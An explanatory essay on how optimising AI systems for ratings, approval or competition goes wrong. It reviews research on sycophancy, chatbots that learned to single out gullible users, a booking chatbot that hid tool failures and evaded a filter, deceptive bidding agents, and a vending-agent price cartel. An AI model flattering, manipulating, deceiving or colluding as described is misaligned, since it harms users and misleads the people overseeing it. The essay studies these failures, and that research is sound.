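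Steiner could reply that people construct rankings too. But some comparisons have the same answer under any sensible reading of what the residents want. Nobody would give up seven points of drainage for 0.01 points of road, in term time or in the holidays. A score has clearly failed when it has made things worse under every reasonable interpretation of people's values. When the answer depends on the interpretation, the builder is choosing an interpretation and shouldn't describe that choice as a measurement.

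Hard optimisation makes such disagreements more common. Carlsmith notes that people's values may be alike mainly because they developed around the same familiar cases. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who only wants to prevent suffering will both vote to fund the clinic, but with unlimited power the first might fill the universe with happiness while the second might leave it empty.

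Carlsmith uses this to test the claim that optimising hard for slightly wrong values destroys almost everything of worth. Taken literally, the claim applies to every other human being as well as to an AI with slightly wrong values, and perhaps even to oneself after reading a persuasive book. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. If one person could optimise hard for their own values without destroying almost everything other people value, some AI systems might be able to as well, depending on how their values differ from people's.

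The town's ratings have the same limitation, because residents have rated only plans they can imagine living with. Their answers are good evidence about moving £1 million from roads to the clinic, but very poor evidence about a town no resident has seen.

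## Keeping the system from changing or exploiting the people it serves

Limiting how many budgets the town's system may search doesn't stop it from influencing the residents who rate them. Suppose the same software writes the town's weekly newsletter. The 150 clinic patients gave Roads a 2. If a series of cheerful articles about resurfacing persuades them to give it a 7, the average rating rises from 6.40 to 7.15, though the council hasn't mended any more potholes. This can happen without anyone planning it, because software that tries many newsletters and keeps the ones that raise ratings will end up with articles like these.

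A system scored on satisfaction can raise its score by changing what people want, or by winning over those who are easiest to sway. Persuasion isn't always bad, since the articles might have told the patients, truthfully, that better roads bring ambulances sooner. But misleading articles would raise the rating just as well. If only a few lonely patients believed whatever the software wrote, it might learn to send the misleading articles to them alone.

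### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had a version of this problem with GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update that reached all users on 25 April made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, including whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

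A made-up example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs ratings get 20% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they get 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

The update did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy, because it measured approval, and the update had trained the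 model to win approval.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials override the testers' impressions.

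This is the company's own early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

### Flattery in the models of 2026

Later models still flatter users. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions. One test measured how often the model agreed with users' stated views about language technology, and another measured how often it answered factual questions accurately when a user kept pushing a different answer.

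| Instructions to the model | Agreed with the user's view | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of these versions or a mildly agreeable one, and 198 others get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, so a developer who chose by satisfaction ratings would have dropped the most accurate version. But the flattering versions didn't score significantly higher than the one with no instructions, so adding flattery to an already agreeable model may not benefit a developer much. With about 50 people per version in each study, small differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

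Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails or in how often people changed their opinions. The harm may fall on someone other than the user. Naveed and Fain cite work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic AI made people in personal conflicts more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The other person in the conflict can't rate the AI's responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Cheng's group also found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than humans do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical.

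Models can learn flattery from sources other than users' approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. The models' scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The developers of these models used fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, so the results are weak evidence about training on live reactions from users.

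In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) help explain why the effect varies. Roughly, training makes a model more agreeable if answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. They found that this difference in reward is common, and they propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep the model from becoming more agreeable.

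### Singling out the users who can be swayed

A model that flatters everybody is easy to catch, but training can also produce behaviour that is harder to notice, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used chatbots that already had safety training, mainly the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play the users and rate the answers. They trained each chatbot repeatedly on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

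| Simulated setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about an addiction or a harmful urge | Support for giving in to it | Encourage the user to give in |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the failure | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it at first | Leave out the risks |
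| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such answers. Williams and colleagues then changed the addiction setting so that most users rewarded sound advice and only 2% rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those 2% and to treat the others properly. It identified the 2% from notes on each user, which described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

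The chatbot also learned from less obvious clues in further experiments, where half the users could be swayed. When the notes differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to tell them apart by colour, and did so faster than it had with the word "gullible". When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, it had to tell them apart during the conversation. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with users who could be swayed and 20% of conversations with the others.

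None of the attempted remedies worked reliably. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filtering model missed this new behaviour even though Williams and colleagues had told it that users couldn't see the booking tool fail.

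The simulated users were unrealistic in places. For example, the booking tool always failed, and harmful choices turned out pleasantly. The experiments therefore can't show how often real chatbots manipulate people. But the result for the 2% means a developer can't dismiss the danger just because most real users give sensible feedback.

### How an average hides harm to 2% of users

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users. On a scale of 0 to 10, each user's welfare is 7, and each rates the chatbot 7. An update makes no difference to 9,800 of them but encourages the other 200 to gamble. Gambling lowers their welfare to 1, but they like the encouragement so much that they rate the chatbot 10.

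| | 9,800 users | 200 users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |
| Rating after | 7 | 10 | 7.06 |
| Welfare before | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |
| Welfare after | 7 | 1 | 6.88 |

The average rating improves. Even if the developer could measure welfare directly, the average would drop by only 0.12. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, a trial that compares 1,000 users of each version has a standard error of about 0.09, so it would often miss a drop of that size. Reading conversations at random is also unreliable, since a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of the affected users.

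If the developer compared only the 20 or so affected users in each half of the trial, the drop of 6 would be obvious, because the standard error would be about 0.6. But the developer would have to measure welfare, because judging by ratings alone, the update would seem to have helped these users most.

### When the system can't tell users apart

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when some users want flattery but the system can't identify them. They trained a small model on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged half of the writers to be at fault.

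The original model told about a third of the writers at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this share almost unchanged. Each 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points, and the change affected everyone. Among people at fault, approval rose by 13 points for those who made no request and by 11 points for those who had asked the model to tell them if they were wrong. The model still distinguished between the two groups of writers as well as before, but it was more likely to approve of both.

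When Zhang and colleagues told the model each user's goal during training, it learned to treat users differently depending on that goal. It approved of users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most of the others. Hiding personal details from a system may therefore replace severe harm to a few users with milder harm to all users.

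Zhang and colleagues suggest checking the mix of users, or adding users who reward disagreement. They also tried several penalties on approval, though not the exact one Shapira and colleagues propose, and the results varied between training runs. They worked mainly with one small model and one family of simulated users. Six empathy-trained models released by other developers were also usable. Five of them approved of people who were at fault and had asked for honesty more often than their original versions did, but they differed from those versions in several ways.

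A system can also exploit people without having learned to do so from their ratings. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant, with a secret instruction to steer customers towards an option the model wouldn't normally recommend. In one case, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. A model that had always recommended the refund now recommended the voucher, and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

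Fourteen of the models pushed the company's option, and twelve used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol, which pushed the option in at most 2.1% of replies. Among the nine open models, the instruction raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it wasn't an issue. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were slightly safer than those who claimed to know a lot, so a builder can't assume that every weakness makes exploitation more likely.

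### Whose preferences count when they change

A builder who wants to prevent undue influence has to decide which version of a person should judge what counts as undue. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight rules and finds that each one either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who rates it at 100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0. If the system adds up Bob's daily ratings, converting him scores −100 on the first day and 100 on every later day, so the total is above 0 from the third day. If only his final opinion counts, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone immediately. Retraining on fresh judgements doesn't help, because a converted Bob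 gives a believer's answers.

Counting only Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he had started out as a believer, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he began to doubt. Original preferences can even be a reason to change someone. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. A system that follows this wish pushes him into a life he comes to hate, and keeps him there because of an ambition he no longer has.

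The system could instead use the preferences people would have developed without it. This lets them change their minds in their own time, but nobody can observe what they would have come to want. The system also wouldn't try to improve on what would have happened without it, even for a gambler who might have gone deeper into debt.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which the system may act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if the system had done nothing. Lessons might pass this test if the person is glad of them both as a beginner and as an expert. But nothing the system can do about conspiracy theories suits both versions of Bob, so it must leave him alone.

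| Whose judgement counts | What speaks for it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person beforehand | The system can't win approval by changing them | It holds them to wishes they have outgrown | They keep asking for things the system refuses |
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | It rewards making them easier to please | Satisfaction rises as their wants shift towards what is easy to supply |
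| The person afterwards | They have the benefit of hindsight | Any influence they end up approving of is allowed | They praise what they once asked the system to prevent |
| The person as they would have been | They can change in their own time | It relies on a guess and gives up on improvement | Estimates of what they would have wanted disagree |
| Every version of them | None of them is worse off in their own eyes | Often the system may do nothing | It turns down most requests |

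We can't tell which rule is right from the numbers alone. If Bob's numbers described someone who dreads exercise and comes to love it, many people would want the system to persuade him. Carroll and colleagues point out that people often help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count, and they hope AI systems can do so acceptably too.

Commercial systems have a further reason to influence people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' preferences towards its own goals and then appears to be only serving those preferences.

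### What a builder can check

A builder could avoid some of these problems by not training on users' reactions, but this feedback is free and plentiful, and a system trained on a reward model instead can exploit that model's errors. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, argues that real feedback reduces that risk. Training on it raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for a reward model. The larger gain is an advantage if people's viewing reflects what they value, but we can't tell from watch time whether they were glad to have watched.

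A builder who does use feedback can compare results for different groups of users. Jiang and colleagues used matched messages, which make this possible without finding vulnerable people first. The builder sends the same question twice, changing only a sentence such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", and compares the answers. This method will miss any group the builder hasn't thought to check, such as people who like red. It will also miss harm that affects all groups equally, as in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, unless the builder also compares the new version with the old one.

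Asking people for their judgement later can reveal costs that they don't see at the time. Clickbait gets clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less, and Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube tried optimising over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait. A traveller whose chatbot lied about a booking will find out at the airport, but one whom the chatbot talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking tool had failed. A converted Bob will still be pleased a year later, and people who stopped using the system may not answer at all.

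Delayed judgements are also safer as a check than as a training target. Training a system to win people's approval a year from now would discourage clickbait, but it could also reward the system for changing those people during the year so that they approve.

The builder can also keep other measures out of training so that the system cannot learn to satisfy them, but these measures detect only what they test for. Williams and colleagues found that their harmful chatbots often scored about the same as before on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. For the version that targeted 2% of users, the scores did not differ at all. Adding safety examples improved the scores without removing the harm. One test that Zhang and colleagues tried counted a warm reply as validating even if it told the writer they were at fault, so it missed the change that mattered.

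Automatic detectors can at least check every reply. Jiang and colleagues trained some that recognised exploitative sales pressure with 79% accuracy when half the replies were exploitative, though they did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training. Suppose such a detector is right 79% of the time about both harmful and harmless replies, and 200 of 10,000 replies are harmful. It would catch 158 of the harmful replies but also flag 2,058 harmless ones, so someone would need to read about 14 flagged replies to find each harmful one.

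## Keeping values intact when agents compete

A system can treat its own users well and still do harm when it meets other systems. The town's software has to deal with the neighbouring town's software, with contractors who want the town's money and with whoever supplies its data. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted Goodhart effects into four kinds. Manheim's later paper, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes five failures that can occur only when there is more than one agent.

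| Failure | How it happens | An example in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Other systems change the world until a measure that used to work stops working | A navigation app sends lorries through the town, and the old link between road spending and ratings breaks |
| Coordination failure | Systems with compatible goals get in each other's way | Two towns each send their only spare ambulance to the same crash |
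| Adversarial misalignment | An opponent looks for cases the system judges badly | A contractor wins with a low bid that skimps on drains, because the software doesn't score drains |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent fakes the data or passes on only part of it | A bus company submits hundreds of false ratings |
| Goal co-option | An opponent controls something the system runs on | The firm that hosts the software edits the score |

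Spoofed ratings and an edited score are security problems, and the town can hire someone to deal with them. Accidental steering and coordination failures are harder to guard against, because nobody intends harm and each system may be working exactly as its owner wants.

### Faithful agents that cooperate badly

Oliver Sourbut, Lewis Hammond and Harriet Wood (2024) separate two problems in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, several people (the principals) each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents then deal with one another. A control problem occurs when an agent fails to act on its own principal's preferences, and a cooperation problem occurs when the agents work badly together. Either can come from conflicting preferences or from a lack of competence.

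Solving the first problem can make the second worse, as the example of the two towns that could cut business taxes shows. Suppose both towns use old software that repeats last year's budget even though their councils want to cut taxes. Neither town cuts taxes, and life in each is worth 6 to the average resident. If both councils then buy an upgrade that does what they ask, both towns cut taxes and life in each is worth 4. A builder who tested each system separately against its own council's wishes would have approved both upgrades.

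### A market that charged for words

Competition can also change how agents behave even when none of them is trying to win. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put 20 agents through 25 rounds of arithmetic. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got the same problem in each round, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each request.

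Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

One of the two markets fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other did not fine mistakes but charged agents 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. A third, neutral condition had no money, and the program replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten copies of others. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

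| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens in round 1 | Tokens in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The fall to 10% happened because the market removed agents that wrote a lot, and those were mostly the agents that got the answers right. An agent planning to cut corners could not have caused it. Nobody told the agents how the market paid them, how well they had done or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rules either.

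Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. A breeder who selects for only one of them changes both, and if the relationship is roughly a straight line, the expected change in the second is

change in accuracy = (covariance of accuracy and tokens / variance of tokens) × change in tokens,

where the covariance and variance refer to differences that offspring inherit. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The link comes from the model, which multiplies large numbers far more reliably if it writes out the steps.

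Some invented prompts show how the two markets rank the same agents in opposite orders:

| Prompt | Tokens | Accuracy | Earnings per round with fines | Earnings per round with token charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show every step | 450 | 90% | 50 | −350 |
| Answer briefly | 150 | 15% | −325 | −50 |
| Give only the number | 60 | 5% | −375 | 40 |

The prompts that evolved in the experiment included "Double-check your calculations" in the market with fines and "Silence is mandatory" in the market with token charges. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

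The neutral condition tested whether rewriting might change the agents by itself. It probably did, since accuracy and token use both rose without any selection, though ten runs were too few to rule out chance. The token charges therefore seem to have worked against a drift towards longer and better answers, which makes the collapse more striking. The drift also makes the success of the fines less impressive, because accuracy ended at 94% with fines and 67% with random replacement alone, so selection may account for only about half of the improvement.

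Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy depends on length, and a market that pays for wrong answers was likely to produce them. The agents also never traded or talked with each other, so the experiment is closer to a company keeping its cheapest prompts without checking the answers than to a real market. But plenty of companies pay by the token, and other correlations are harder to foresee than the one between length and accuracy. For example, Pilgrim and colleagues cite a study in which training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in many unrelated ways.

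### Moloch's Bargain, row by row

The agents in that market never saw a customer, but in *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained models directly on what an audience liked. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for US congressional candidates or social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people who chose between two versions of each message.

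El and Zou trained the models in two ways. The first used only the versions that most of the audience chose, and the second also taught the model to predict the reasons the audience gave. They matched each trained model against its original version and used GPT-4o to check about 1,000 messages from each for harmful content. In the table, "extra wins" are percentage points above the 50% expected if the two models were equal. "Other harm" means populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts.

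| Setting | Model | Trained on | Extra wins | False claims, before and after | Other harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Choices | 0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% | – |
| Sales | Qwen | Choices and reasons | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | – |
| Sales | Llama | Choices | 6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% | – |
| Sales | Llama | Choices and reasons | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | – |
| Elections | Qwen | Choices | 2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
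| Elections | Qwen | Choices and reasons | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama | Choices | 4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections | Llama | Choices and reasons | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Choices | 5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media | Qwen | Choices and reasons | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
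| Social media | Llama | Choices | 2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media | Llama | Choices and reasons | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 points when trained on choices alone, which raised its deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain of 4.9 points with increases in disinformation and populism that El and Zou measured in Qwen, which had gained 2.4 points. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method. The 6.3-point gain also means that the trained model won about 56 of every 100 contests with its earlier self, not that it sold 6.3% more.

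Many of the harms were rare to begin with, so small changes look large as percentages. Qwen's false sales claims rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,000 to about 14, and its sales hardly improved. The best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, reflects a larger increase, from about 17 posts in 1,000 to about 48. But when Llama did the same task, its disinformation fell by more than a quarter while it won more of the audience.

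The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, instead of by short biographies. On average, populism and misleading sales claims again increased, election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

To test whether the sales skills worked on people, El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the Llama model trained on choices and reasons and one from the original model. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This is good evidence that training with simulated customers can improve a model's ability to sell. The experiment didn't test whether real customers would reward false claims, particularly after they received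 the product.

Lying can explain very little of Llama's success. Its win rate rose by 5.93 points, while the share of pitches with false claims rose by 0.32 points. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would account for about a twentieth of the gain. The increase in false claims is still worrying, because El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. But in this case dishonesty looks more like a by-product of becoming persuasive than a requirement for it.

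This result may also owe little to Moloch. During training, each model's drafts competed only with each other, and no rival responded. A company with no competitors could get the same result by training on its customers' approval, so the experiment mainly shows Goodhart's law. Competition matters because it makes such training hard to refuse, just as the fish farmers who saw Steve's profits found it hard not to copy him.

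### Agents that rewrite their own strategies

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from competing with an opponent. In each of 50 invented scenarios, two agents bid for a client's contract. Each had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and deadlines, but the client saw only what the bidders said. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions once. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor that could compare the bidders' claims with their profiles.

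The following results are for agents that had no instructions about deception, before and after the rewrite:

| Model | Contracts won | Sessions with a falsehood | Turns containing deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
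| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but their results show only that it became more frequent. The agents already said something false in at least 84% of sessions before they had learned anything, so deception didn't emerge from the rewriting. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rivals can't displace it over many generations, and these agents went through only one.

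It is also unclear whether lying won the contracts. When Ying and colleagues let pairs of agents argue over several turns, agents with explicit permission to deceive did so more, but the win rate stayed the same or fell in all seven pairings. When Kimi was paired with Qwen, for instance, the share of deceptive turns rose from 36% to 62% while the win rate fell from 80% to 66%. Some agents also rewrote their instructions with a request to favour honesty, and Gemini then won every contract.

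That second result is less encouraging than it sounds, because although the honesty-guided agents were deceptive in fewer turns, the auditor counted more deceptive claims per session from Gemini and Kimi than after the unguided rewrite. Ying and colleagues interpret this count as rhetorical effort, although they define it as a number of false claims. When they moved strategies from one scenario to nine new ones, Qwen won all nine with a deceptive strategy and about two thirds with an honest one. They take this as evidence that lies transfer more easily between tasks. This is plausible, since a bidder can claim ten years of experience in any industry, but nine scenarios are too few to be sure.

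### A year of running vending machines

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied agents with more to lose. Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the company Andon Labs, usually has four agents, each running a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, owes a fee of $2 a day and leaves the game if it doesn't pay for ten days in a row. The agents set prices, order stock and can email one another. They are instructed to make a profit, and their instructions neither encourage nor prohibit lying.

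Li and colleagues examined 2,583 emails from 20 such years, involving 13 models. One model classified each email, and a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. By this standard, 12.6% were misaligned. Every simulated year had at least one misaligned email, and about three quarters of the agents sent at least one.

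Most of these were false claims, but some agents also tried to form a cartel. One wrote to a rival under the name Charlie Downs and suggested that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. If the rival had accepted, both agents would have served their owners faithfully and cooperated well, at the expense of the machines' customers. A builder who measures only control and cooperation between those involved in the deal would count the cartel as a success.

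Agents under business pressure were more likely to misbehave. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock, and 1.65 times as high when it was replying to a misaligned email. For an email that would otherwise have a 12.6% chance of being misaligned, the chance is about 19% under either condition. These are associations in observed behaviour, so low stock may not be the cause. Li and colleagues found no evidence that more capable models exploited weaker ones, and a model's performance didn't predict how often it misbehaved.

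This is better evidence about ordinary behaviour than the bidding contests are, because nobody designed the situation to tempt the agents into lying. It also suggests that an agent tested in comfortable conditions may look more honest than it will be when its business is close to failing.

### When competition helps the user

There is also a theory of how competition between badly aligned systems can serve people well. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a user who gets advice from several AI providers. Each provider knows things she doesn't and has its own preferences about what she should do. None of them needs to share her goals, as long as some weighted average of their utilities comes close to hers. In symbols, there must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

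w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c

is within ε of the user's utility for every action she could take and every way the world could be. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull of the providers' utilities.

In the paper's courtroom example, a judge with two advisers wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, but each gains more when the verdict is right.

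| Verdict | Defendant | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | Guilty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convict | Innocent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquit | Guilty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquit | Innocent | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In every row the lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so the condition holds exactly. Both lawyers know whether the defendant is guilty, while the judge knows only that two thirds of defendants are. Each lawyer chooses in advance a rule for what to tell her.

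Suppose first that each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who hears nothing will convict. The defence lawyer says that every innocent defendant is innocent, and says the same of half the guilty ones. Half of the defendants he calls innocent are therefore guilty, but the judge breaks ties in favour of acquittal, so she acquits everyone he calls innocent. Her average payoff is 1.67, the same as if she had convicted every defendant without listening to either lawyer.

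Suppose the lawyers take each other into account. The prosecutor is getting 0.67 on average. He would get 1.33 by revealing the truth in every case, so he does, and the judge's payoff rises to 2, the highest possible. The same reasoning rules out any stable outcome in which she gets less than 2. In such an outcome, the lawyers' payoffs would also add up to less than 2, so at least one of them would be getting less than he would if the truth came out. Since either lawyer can reveal the truth alone, that lawyer would do so.

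Collina and colleagues prove a general version of this. In any Nash equilibrium, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned provider would give her, minus 2ε, even if she doesn't know the weights. One version of the theorem requires that a single aligned provider could lead her to the best action. Another drops this requirement but has her test all the providers and then use only the best.

They also tested whether real models meet the condition. They gave one model 100 differently worded prompts for rating films, and looked for the weighted combination that came closest to the average human rating. Its error was over 70% smaller than that of the best single prompt. For moral judgements, where another prompt stood in for the human, the error was about 52% smaller. In survey data, combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's opinions better than the best single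 model did. Finally, they calculated equilibria for small markets of up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and going from one provider to two often helped her a lot. The researchers computed each provider's best strategy from tables of utilities, rather than having language models compete.

A weighted average can't remove a bias that all the providers share. Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults models sponsored by rival drug companies, each of which favours its own drug. Suppose there are two companies, and each model's utility is the patient's health plus a bonus of 0.4 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the two adds 0.2 to each drug, so it compares the drugs fairly with each other, but it is still biased towards prescribing one of them when the best treatment is rest. The best choice of c leaves an error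 of 0.1, and the theorem allows the doctor to lose up to 0.2. Adding more drug companies wouldn't guarantee that she hears about rest.

More providers help if their errors are independent. Collina and colleagues calculate how many are enough when each model's utility equals the user's plus random error. With 10 possible actions, 10 possible states of the world, an ε of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, their formula gives 415 providers. Fewer may be enough in practice, but only a handful of companies train the leading models, and they train them on much of the same data.

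### What the user has to be able to judge

The courtroom and the bidding contests give opposite results largely because the judge understands her advisers, while the client doesn't understand the bidders. Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows how each provider behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. If the defence lawyer calls half of the guilty defendants innocent, the judge knows this and discounts his word accordingly. The client in *Evolving Deception* had only the bidders' claims, and it hired agents it had previously turned down, even though their abilities hadn't improved since.

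The simulated shoppers in *Moloch's Bargain* were in a similar position. One of the trained models advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The shoppers saw only the pitch, so they couldn't check it against the description. El and Zou expect that real users, who have other sources of information, might penalise fabrications and reduce the problem.

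The arithmetic market is the closest comparison between a buyer who checks answers and one who doesn't. Starting from the same prompt, the same model ended at 94% accuracy in a market that fined every mistake and at 10% in one where only the bill counted. This isn't a clean test of checking, because only the second market charged for tokens. Still, an agent's earnings in the second market didn't depend on whether its answers were right, and nothing in that market could have kept accuracy up.

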